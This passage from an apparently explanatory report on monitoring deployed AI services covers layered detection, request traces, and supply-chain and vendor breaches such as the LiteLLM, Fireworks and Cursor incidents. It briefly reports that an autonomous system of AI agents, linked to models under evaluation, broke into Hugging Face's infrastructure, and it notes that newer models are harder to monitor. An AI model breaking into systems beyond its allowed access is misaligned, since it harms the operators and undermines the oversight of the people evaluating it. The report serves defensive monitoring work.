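| Large-scale impacts | Returns refused after the assistant had approved them | Retailers' returns records | Monthly | Ten cases, or the same mistake at two retailers | Chief executive | Retailers |

The two-point threshold works if the baseline comes from many earlier runs. With a normal score of 92%, chance alone would trigger it less than once a year, and a real fall to 88% would trigger it in about 97% of runs.

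The developer can start on the first three rows today. For security and compliance, it needs data from its suppliers, so before signing a contract it should make sure the terms include the right to see access logs and deletion records. If a supplier refuses, the developer should keep the row in the plan and mark it "not monitored" so that later readers can see the gap.

The last row depends on the retailers. Their refused returns also provide labels that the assistant otherwise lacks, although weeks late. If two retailers report the same mistake in the same month, the cause is probably something they share, such as the hosted model, rather than an outdated help page at one of them.

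The categories overlap. NIST's definition of human factors includes the quality of a system's outputs, so a wrong answer about returns could fall under either human factors or functionality. This matters little as long as one named person receives the signal. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored. It is also hard to measure, since a shopper who repeats her question may have disliked a correct answer.

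### Layers of detection

Staff cannot read every conversation, and a program fast enough to check each reply before the shopper sees it will miss things. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies deal with this by checking in layers:

- **Fast filters** screen every request and reply. For the assistant, one filter could block any reply that gives a returns period other than the retailer's.
- **Slower review** takes a second look at the exchanges that the filters flagged. Here a second model could compare the reply with the help page and decide whether staff need to see it.
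- **Periodic analysis of stored logs** looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as wrong answers that occur mostly in one language.
- **Reports from users** cover what the automatic layers missed, as they did for many of Microsoft's generative AI incidents.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 exchanges a day, and 20 of them contain a serious mistake.

1. The fast filters catch 80% of the mistakes, which is 16, and wrongly flag 2% of the good replies, which is about 200.
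2. The slower review keeps 90% of the real mistakes, about 14, and 5% of the false alarms, about 10.
3. Staff read about 24 exchanges, and more than half of them contain a real mistake.

At two minutes each, this takes staff about 50 minutes a day, whereas reading all 216 flagged exchanges would take more than seven hours. About six mistakes a day still get past the first two layers, and staff can find those only through the log analysis and user reports.

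The second model can also fail. If it is the same hosted model that wrote the replies, a fault that damages the replies may damage the reviews too, so a model from another supplier is safer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models are generally harder to monitor than earlier ones.

Developers should count the wrong replies that a filter blocks, even though shoppers never see them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If the filter normally blocks five replies a day that give the wrong returns period and suddenly blocks 80, something has changed, even though no shopper has complained.

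### What a request trace must record

Once a layer has flagged a reply, somebody has to find the part that caused the mistake. A request trace is a record of one request's path through the service, with an entry for each step, such as the database search or the call to the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, lists fields for calls to a model. These include the model that the developer requested, the model that answered, the settings, any error, and identifiers for the conversation and the reply. The assistant's developer would need those and a few more:

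- the version of its own instructions to the model
- the build number of its software, which leads to the component inventory for that build and so to the exact version of the routing library
- the help-page passages that the search returned, with the date of each page
- each tool call, meaning a request from the model to run another program such as an order lookup, with its inputs and result
- the verdict of every filter

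Suppose the assistant tells a shopper that she has 60 days to return her shoes. If the trace lists a help page that the retailer replaced last month, the database needs an update. If it lists the current page, which gives 30 days, the search worked and the problem is in the model or the instructions. The engineer can then compare wrong answers with right ones. If all the wrong ones came from the newest build, the engineer can start by checking what changed in that build.

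Naveed and colleagues also argue for keeping search and answer apart, and add that problems in the tool calls may not show in the final answer. For example, the assistant might look up the same order nine times, or reach the right answer through an action it should never have taken.

The developer's trace ends where the request enters the supplier's system. During the Claude faults of 2025, a customer's trace would probably have contained the correct model name even for requests that reached the wrong servers. The reply's identifier is the most useful field in such a case, because the supplier can use it to search its own records. A trace may also name the wrong provider. OpenTelemetry warns that many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software may label a request as OpenAI's when another company's model answered it. Recording the server's address as well helps to identify the actual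 provider.

OpenTelemetry still marks most of the fields in *gen ai*, its list of field names, as in development. It tells existing tools to keep producing the older version by default, so two libraries may describe the same call differently. The list also includes fields for a quality score, such as "correct" or "incorrect", so a developer can store a reviewer's verdict with the exchange.

The standard makes message text optional because it is likely to contain personal data. Without the text, an engineer can see that a search returned the right page but not what the assistant told the shopper. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a few weeks and the rest of the trace for a year.

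### What makes monitoring difficult

Workshop participants wanted thresholds for deciding when a change calls for action, but found no agreed ones. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues proposed in July 2026 contain no universal thresholds either, but they describe how a developer can set its own. The developer decides in advance how many false alarms and how many missed incidents it will accept, and keeps count of both. It reviews its thresholds every month or quarter, and after any model update or filter change. Under the guidelines, rules that mute repeated alerts must never hide severe alerts or a new kind of problem.

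Counting misses takes much longer than counting false alarms. In the example above, the fast filters miss four mistakes among the nearly 9,800 exchanges they don't flag. If staff read a random 200 of those every day, they would find one missed mistake about every 12 days. A reliable estimate of the miss rate would take months, and the model may well change before then.

The right frequency for checks was another open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Sidhu and colleagues suggest setting a target for the mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk. If a fault can begin at any moment, and each check has the same independent chance of finding it, the average delay is:

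delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Here T is the time between checks and p is the chance that one check finds the fault. A weekly test that never misses takes 3.5 days on average to find a fault, and one that finds it half the time takes 10.5 days. A developer who wants to hear of a wrong returns policy within two days therefore needs to test more than once a week. The measured average can also be misleading because it leaves out undetected incidents.

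Participants complained of logs scattered across different systems, and the plan for the assistant has this problem. The developer, the model supplier, the log vendor and the retailers each hold part of the evidence. A retailer can match a refused return with the conversation that caused it only if someone has arranged in advance for the retailer to store the conversation's identifier with the order. Third-party applications are also hard to monitor. If the retailer connects its own delivery-tracking program to the assistant, the developer may see the answers it returns but not how the program produced them or what it does with shoppers' data. One participant said of such applications, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

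Privacy limits how far better records can solve this. According to some of the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, and timestamps and other details can identify a person even after names are removed. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible while keeping enough to reconstruct an incident. They admit that these aims conflict and leave each organisation to find its own balance.

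Participants also repeatedly raised cost. One said customers have no reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and others had trouble hiring people who could run it. When money is short, developers tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is good. In the assistant's plan, the first three rows are the easy ones to measure, so security at the log vendor is likely to go unmonitored.

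Participants were also unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour. A flaw in a library goes into a vulnerability record, but a hosted model that has started to misstate dates has no range of affected versions to list there, and the customer cannot install a patch. If the assistant shows one shopper another's address, the developer may not know at first whether the cause is a caching bug or the model. It is probably best to send the same trace to the supplier's security contact and its support desk, and let the supplier decide which team should handle it. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and laws add further definitions.

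Suppliers' published policies are a limited guide to how they find and handle problems. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. All 11 mentioned monitoring their models' outputs, but five did so only vaguely. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described tools for monitoring or tracing what happens in customers' products. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish. The frameworks also deal mainly with misuse and dangerous capabilities, so a developer worried about wrong answers should ask the supplier how it would find out about them.

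### The case for government-linked monitoring

Suppose 30 developers use the same hosted model, and in one week each finds two or three strange answers about refunds. Each developer would probably attribute them to chance. Someone who had all 30 sets of reports and knew which model each developer used would see 60 to 90 strange answers, all from the same supplier's model.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should make it possible to link three kinds of information that different parties hold. Companies that host models know how much each industry uses them, and developers of applications know what people use them for. Information on incidents and their effects usually comes from outside observers. Each kind is much more informative when combined with the others. For example,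 fifty complaints are far more alarming if they come from a thousand conversations than if they come from a million.

They suggest that governments start cheaply, by collecting reports of harm from public sources, and then ask companies for specific figures. Answering could be voluntary at first, with laws requiring it where safety depends on the answer. Governments could also fund outside researchers and give them access to data that companies keep private.

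One of the proposed figures, the number of minutes each month that a model host is unavailable, would directly help the assistant's developer. Britain's financial regulator already monitors the same figure for payment companies. Stein and colleagues concede that competition gives hosts a reason to keep downtime low anyway. But customers still have to rely on status pages, which Wu found rarely give a cause. A regulator could ask hosts to report the cause of each outage as well as its length.

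Evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Stein and colleagues report that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow, so a government that collected AI incident reports without acting on them would probably achieve little.

They raise several objections to their own proposal:

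- **Privacy.** People put personal details into their conversations with AI. Researchers can ask users to donate their logs, but people who know that somebody will read their conversations may write differently, and those who agree may not be typical.
- **Cost and independence.** Monitoring that the industry pays for can be poor, while independent monitors need both money and access.
- **Misuse.** A detailed account of how a safeguard failed may help the next attacker.
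- **Commercial secrets.** Figures on who uses which model could show competitors where to look for customers. Full confidentiality has its own cost, because it can set a company's interests against public safety.

Openly released models are a further difficulty, because people can run them on their own machines and no host sees the traffic.

These objections are much stronger against some data than others. Data on downtime and its causes contains no personal details and would give attackers little help, so the case for collecting it is good. Conversation logs are far more sensitive, and a government would need a specific question to justify asking for them. Counts of misuse have a different problem, because a company that has to publish how much misuse it detects has a reason to detect less, as Stein and colleagues note.

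Participants in NIST's workshops made many of the same complaints about missing information. This supports the proposal less than it seems to, because Rao and colleagues used the 2024 paper as one of the starting points for their reading, and Stein reviewed a draft of their report.

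## March 2026: malicious releases of the LiteLLM library

LiteLLM is an open-source routing library like the one in the customer-support assistant. Developers write every request in one format, and LiteLLM translates it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another supplier. It therefore needs a key for each supplier it calls. The machine it runs on often also holds database passwords and cloud credentials, and a build machine may hold the keys a company uses to publish its own software.

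On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. These versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them and were available for about two and a half hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

### From a security scanner to the package index

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy automatically as a safety check.

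*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of what went wrong. The build system had not pinned Trivy's version, so it fetched the malicious one. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps, including a long-lived token for publishing on PyPI. Trend Micro, citing CrowdStrike's analysis, reports that the real scan still ran afterwards and produced its normal output, so LiteLLM's engineers had no failed build to investigate.

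The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials only where a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, while 1.82.8 stole them wherever it was installed.

### A frozen laptop

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, was the first to report the releases, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) names him as the discoverer. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives a timeline. At 10:58, six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8, McMahon's code editor started an old plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. The plug-in didn't pin a version of LiteLLM, so the newest one downloaded automatically. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly. The laptop froze with about 11,000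 processes running, and McMahon forced it to restart at 11:09.

McMahon asked Claude Code to find the cause. Claude Code first attributed the problem to its own ordinary activity, which McMahon doubted, and by 11:40 the search had found the malicious file. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded LiteLLM again in an isolated environment, confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the malicious file, and emailed PyPI's security team. An email to LiteLLM's maintainers followed at 12:00, a public warning at 12:02 and posts on Reddit at 12:04.

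An update at 13:03 in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account had closed the public report on the project's page as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the maintainer's accounts. A developer that relies only on a library's own page for warnings can therefore miss the most serious ones.

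The first report came after 79 minutes, which was quick compared with the five days that the malicious torchtriton package went unnoticed in 2022, but it took some luck. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, McMahon agrees with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that without the bug the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer. That is surely true of McMahon's laptop but less certain for PyPI as a whole, which works with researchers who scan new packages and received 13 reports from users, although some of those reports may have followed McMahon's public warning.

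### How long the releases were available

Published accounts differ on when PyPI quarantined LiteLLM and so stopped further downloads. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Security Update* that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), a repost of an account by the security company Snyk, gives about three hours, ending at roughly 13:38.

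The two short figures must be wrong, because McMahon could still download the malicious version at 11:58. PyPI received its first report at that same time, 1 hour 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload. It imposed the quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload, at about 13:11. Snyk's figure is 27 minutes later. PyPI's is better, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and an outsider may have noticed it later.

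The maintainers tell users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. Using the longer window takes little extra work and allows for errors in anyone's timeline.

The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the full 152 minutes. Neither count is the number of victims, because an automated build may download the package again every time it runs. PyPI's count works out at about 780 downloads a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI therefore estimates that 40 to 50% of installations had no pinned version and took the newest release.

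### What would have protected a developer

| Measure | Effect on 24 March | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning the version | Keeps both releases out | Fixes wait until somebody changes the pin |
| Checking the file's hash | Keeps both releases out | A new list of hashes with every update |
| Waiting three days before adopting a release | Keeps both releases out | Urgent fixes arrive three days late unless exempted |
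| Component inventory | Prevents nothing, but shows which builds to investigate | Low for products; laptops and temporary build machines need separate records |
| Limiting outbound connections | Probably blocks the theft on a server | Somebody has to maintain the list of permitted addresses |
| Replacing every credential | Ends the attackers' access, but cannot recover what they have already copied | Hours or days of work, and an outage if a program still needs an old key |

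FutureSearch's main project was safe because it pinned LiteLLM to versions below 1.77.3, but the forgotten plug-in on the same laptop was not. Of the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, 88% would have accepted a malicious version. A lock file records the exact version of every package in a build. It protects the company that keeps it, but not people who install that company's library, because their installers select versions afresh.

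Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* points out that the quarantine blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the safe ones. FutureSearch recorded the end of the quarantine at 20:15. Even a careful developer who needed to rebuild the support assistant in those seven hours would have needed a stored copy of the package.

Checking hashes added little to pinning for LiteLLM itself, since the attackers released new versions and left the old files alone. It mattered more with Trivy, where the attackers also pointed 76 of the 77 existing version labels on an add-on for automated builds at malicious code. Users who had pinned one of those labels got the malware, unless they had pinned the hash of the code instead. A matching hash shows only that a file is the one somebody recorded earlier. McMahon found that the malicious LiteLLM package listed hashes for its own files,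 including the malicious one.

### Waiting before adopting a release

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. A one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, but even three days would have been too short to block the malicious torchtriton package.

Cooldowns work partly because other people install new releases immediately. If everyone had used one, McMahon's laptop would not have frozen that morning. However, researchers who scan new packages do not need to wait, and many other people will skip the cooldown through inattention, as FutureSearch did. Relying on early installers would become a serious problem if nearly everybody adopted cooldowns, but that is a long way off when almost half of installations take the newest version.

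A larger drawback is the delay to urgent fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that could let outsiders reach its database without logging in. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after the warning had spread widely. If a fix and its warning come out together, a three-day wait leaves a service exposed for about a day and a half after such attacks begin. LiteLLM released this fix before the warning, which shortened that exposure.

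PyPI therefore advises combining the cooldown with a vulnerability scanner. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, exempt security fixes from the cooldown by default. For the support assistant, a three-day cooldown with that exemption is sensible, provided that somebody checks that each exempted release corresponds to a real vulnerability notice.

Staying months behind on upgrades can leave a service without security fixes. LiteLLM's maintainers shipped 79 such fixes in August 2026 alone, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates*, and they send them only to the last four minor versions. FutureSearch became wary of LiteLLM upgrades partly because of the March attack, and its *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes the billing failure that resulted. On 4 June, FutureSearch moved to a release whose new default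 removed the labels that its billing relied on. A newer release had already fixed this, but FutureSearch usually stayed a version or two behind. It charged customers almost nothing for six and a half days because its alerts covered spending that rose too fast but not spending that fell to zero.

### Finding the damage afterwards

As with torchtriton, an inventory check could not detect the malicious releases until somebody published a notice. The official machine-readable notice, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), appeared at 16:15, three hours after the quarantine. Even then, an inventory of FutureSearch's products would not have listed McMahon's copy, which arrived through a code editor plug-in. Companies also had to search the logs of automated builds, and LiteLLM's maintainers published community-written scripts for this.

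The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where the project keeps its source code. A simple script that compared PyPI with GitHub before each update would have detected the difference and could have raised an alarm within minutes.

Another sign was the malware's outbound connections to two internet addresses, which resembled the names of LiteLLM and a security company but did not belong to them. The assistant's routing library needs to reach the model supplier, the document database, the log vendor and little else. A firewall that permits only those connections would probably have stopped the data from leaving, and its log would have shown the attempt. This rule is hard to apply to a programmer's laptop, which contacts hundreds of addresses a day. McMahon's editor requested network access as the machine was freezing, but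 such requests are easy to overlook.

Once the malware has run, staff need to replace the exposed credentials as well as delete it. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every machine or build job that installed a malicious version as having exposed all its credentials. For the assistant, these would be the keys for each model supplier, the database password, the log vendor's key, the cloud account credentials and any others the machine could read, whether or not LiteLLM used them. Staff can replace a key without interrupting the service for shoppers by creating the new key, switching the service over and then revoking the old key, but the attackers can use the old key until it is revoked. For a powerful cloud credential, it is better to revoke at once and accept an outage.

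### What emerged in August

FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data. The wider harm became clearer in August 2026, when security companies analysed an archive of stolen files. The CyberSec Guru reports that Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files and linked some of them to 2,488 company domains, while CloudSEK estimated that the theft may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. Corgea (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations.

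eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* overstates the exposure by repeating an estimate of 434,000 exposed build pipelines. That is the number of files, and one build can leave several. The theft of a file also does not show that anyone later used the credentials in it to break in.

Most of the exposure did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the 2,500 affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, which suggests they were exposed through Trivy. Only about 125 first appeared later. LiteLLM's true share could be larger, because the archive consists of files from build systems and may leave out laptops and running services. Still, a company that checked only for LiteLLM in March and found nothing could easily have missed its exposure through Trivy.

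### A new release process, and a second attack

PyPI's report contains more advice than changes to the index. Its main new evidence is about automatic quarantine, which takes effect when enough trusted reporters flag a package. This happened on 27 March to telnyx, a telephony library hit by the same campaign, but the malicious releases were still available for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. PyPI also announced that from version 26.1, planned for April, pip would accept a waiting period specified in days, as another installer, uv, already did.

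LiteLLM's maintainers paused releases, replaced their credentials and published version 1.83.0 on 30 March from a rebuilt system that ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. They adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads only from a named build process and issues credentials that soon expire. They also began signing their container images, the ready-to-run packages that many companies install instead of the library. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack, and it probably would have, because the attackers used a stolen long-lived token.

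Another malicious release followed on 21 October 2026, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a key that the company accidentally made public on 27 May. Staff noticed the mistake, removed the file containing the key and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. Earlier in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had also relaxed a rule that required a special account tied to a device in its office to approve each release, though Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

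The release was on PyPI from 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images stayed up until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people with access to them. Users of the official images had been safe in March, but *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this time even the "latest" and "main-stable" labels pointed to malicious images. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because LiteLLM's own system had produced it. Pinning a version or waiting a day before installing a new release would still have protected users.

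*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious releases. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, so a developer who replaced its keys the next morning may have been too late.

Since October, LiteLLM has stopped storing a signing key that attackers could steal, and it has opened a private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix as a blueprint before users have upgraded. Organisations in the registry get those fixes early, but everyone else gets them when attackers do, so the exemption for security fixes is the most important part of any waiting period.

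## November 2025 to November 2026: breaches at companies that serve AI developers

Four companies that serve AI developers reported break-ins between November 2025 and November 2026: Mixpanel, Braintrust, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI. When a vendor holds a developer's data or keys, a thief can take them without touching the developer's own machines, and the developer may notice nothing. Engineers could find the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 because those ran on developers' machines. Most of the developers affected by the vendor break-ins heard about the theft from the vendor, so their options depended on how soon the vendor told them and how much it knew.

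### Email addresses, model keys and shared models

Mixpanel measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

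The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no conversations, passwords or API keys, so OpenAI did not ask anyone to replace a key. OpenAI warned people about phishing instead, because a fake email is more convincing when it quotes a real account identifier. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other vendors.

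Braintrust makes a product that tests and monitors AI systems, and it stores the keys that customers use to reach their models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company discovered on 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, that hackers had accessed one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It emailed customers the next day with signs of intrusion to look for, and recommended that they replace every organisation-level model key they had stored with it.

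Braintrust warned every organisation that had stored a key, even though it had confirmed only one affected customer. Three others had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage. Warning everyone was the right decision, because replacing a key is usually quick and a thief can start using one immediately. Criminals also resell stolen access to models, which is known as LLMjacking. Investigators at Google and its security business Mandiant reported seeing fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). At that rate, waiting a week for certainty could cost a customer far more than an unnecessary key change.

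Braintrust's tool for monitoring AI systems gave attackers a way to reach its customers' model accounts. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such product "becomes a credential warehouse". Developers who buy a monitoring product should therefore monitor its vendor along with their other suppliers.

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) later linked the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time.

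Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its security software uses a language model to separate warning signs from routine activity, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

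Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software packages were clean. This matters more than the stolen data to developers who download models, because a tampered model would end up in their own services. Developers who had recorded hashes of their model files before July could also check their own downloads. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

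It also advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. When its staff sent the attack records to commercial hosted models for analysis, the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model instead.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them train their own. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives a timeline based on the company's bulletins and its customers' notices. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test models, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks.

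The first public bulletin reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or live requests. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, dates that bulletin to 9 October.

The second break-in came through one of Fireworks' suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. Attackers breached the supplier on 23 October. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, cites a source who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with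 customer data.

A fuller account followed on 9 November, after Fireworks had brought in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found that the breach was wider than the October bulletin had indicated. The first intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights.

Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened access to its networks and storage. It also temporarily switched off batch processing and the tools customers used to upload and download datasets, so even customers who had lost no data could lose part of the service.

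Fireworks linked the first break-in to a criminal group motivated by money. Bloomberg reports that the company did not identify who was behind the second. 杨 describes both as stages of one attack by one group, which is possible but unproven. According to David, Fireworks had not explained as of 15 November how the attackers first got its internal credentials.

### Uber's missing alert

On 10 November, Uber began notifying people that an intruder had obtained their driver's licence details through a service provider. Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, reports that the intruder accessed images of licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Arghire (2026), in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*, reports that the people affected were drivers.

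The provider was almost certainly Fireworks. Uber's notice does not name it, and Delgado writes that Uber has not confirmed the name. But Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, reports that Uber did confirm it and referred further questions to Fireworks. The dates also fit:

- **6 October:** Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials.
- **7 October:** an intruder used compromised credentials to access Uber's data, according to the state filings that David cites.
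- **9 October:** the provider told Uber, which cut its data connections to the provider.
- **13 October:** Uber's investigation established that the intruder had accessed personal information.

The last two dates come from Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report on the notice. If the provider was Fireworks, the intruder reached Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the problem. An immediate warning to every customer whose credentials might be at risk could have prevented this theft if Uber had acted on it within hours.

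Uber had built the cloud storage specifically for the provider's work, and Uber's Cloud Security team oversaw it. Uber said the team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". The timeline supports this, since Uber learned of the intrusion from the provider and then needed four days to establish what the intruder had accessed.

But Uber's explanation is incomplete. A valid credential gets an intruder past the login check, but it does not hide an unfamiliar internet address or an unusually large download. Either Uber had no alerts for such signs, or the intruder's activity looked enough like the provider's normal work to avoid triggering them. The explanation fits both possibilities, which require different fixes.

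The credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems, which limited the damage. Uber cut the connections as soon as it heard from the provider, and it deleted or replaced the credentials associated with the provider. It had found no misuse of the data by the time it sent its notices. It offered the people affected free credit monitoring.

### Notion's two warnings

Notion makes software for notes and documents. It used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort AI chat transcripts into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a daily timeline:

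- **2 November, evening:** Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data. Notion found that it included artificial test data and no customer data.
- **3 November, by morning:** Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks.
- **4 November:** Notion deleted all its data from Fireworks.
- **6 November:** Fireworks told Notion that attackers might have accessed customer data.
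- **8 November:** Fireworks confirmed which data they had accessed.
- **9 November:** Notion contacted the affected customers.

The final dataset included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces. Notion advised those customers to treat the contents as exposed and to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. It also switched off Insights and stopped running open models through Fireworks.

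Notion reacted well to the first warning by disconnecting from the supplier overnight, even though the warning appeared to concern only test data and waiting would have been reasonable. Disconnecting could not retrieve the transcripts the attackers had already copied, but it stopped new data from going to a supplier that did not yet know how much it had lost.

Before deleting data held by a vendor, a developer should save its own list of that data. Otherwise it has to rely on the vendor's account of what the attackers could have taken, which the vendor may still be working out.

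### How one key led to a malicious extension

Cursor, a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of users' sessions with its coding agent. Most of the records came from 2025, and all came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what followed:

1. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records.
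2. A small number of them contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the outside tools that Cursor's staff relied on.
3. Those tools contained old source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's extension marketplace.

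According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malicious extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it. The attacker had changed only the copies Cursor stored, not those in the public registry from which Cursor takes extensions. As with LiteLLM, a script that regularly compared the two could have detected the change.

Cursor says its own monitoring found the intruder, even though the key was valid. This is more encouraging than the Uber case, but Cursor's account does not show that the first download set off an alert. The monitoring may have detected only the later activity in Cursor's own tools. Cursor gives no date for the theft of the records or for any warning from Fireworks.

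After Cursor learned of the breach, it deactivated the vendor's key and moved all its model requests away from Fireworks. It replaced every credential used in its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, and temporarily disabled more services than the evidence required. Some features stopped working as a result. Cursor last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

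Cursor and Notion both name Fireworks as the source of their data losses, and Fireworks named both as affected customers. But neither customer says which of the two break-ins exposed its data. As David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor. If Uber's provider was Fireworks, Uber's data was taken before the second break-in. Either break-in could have exposed Notion's and Cursor's data.

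### How long the warnings took

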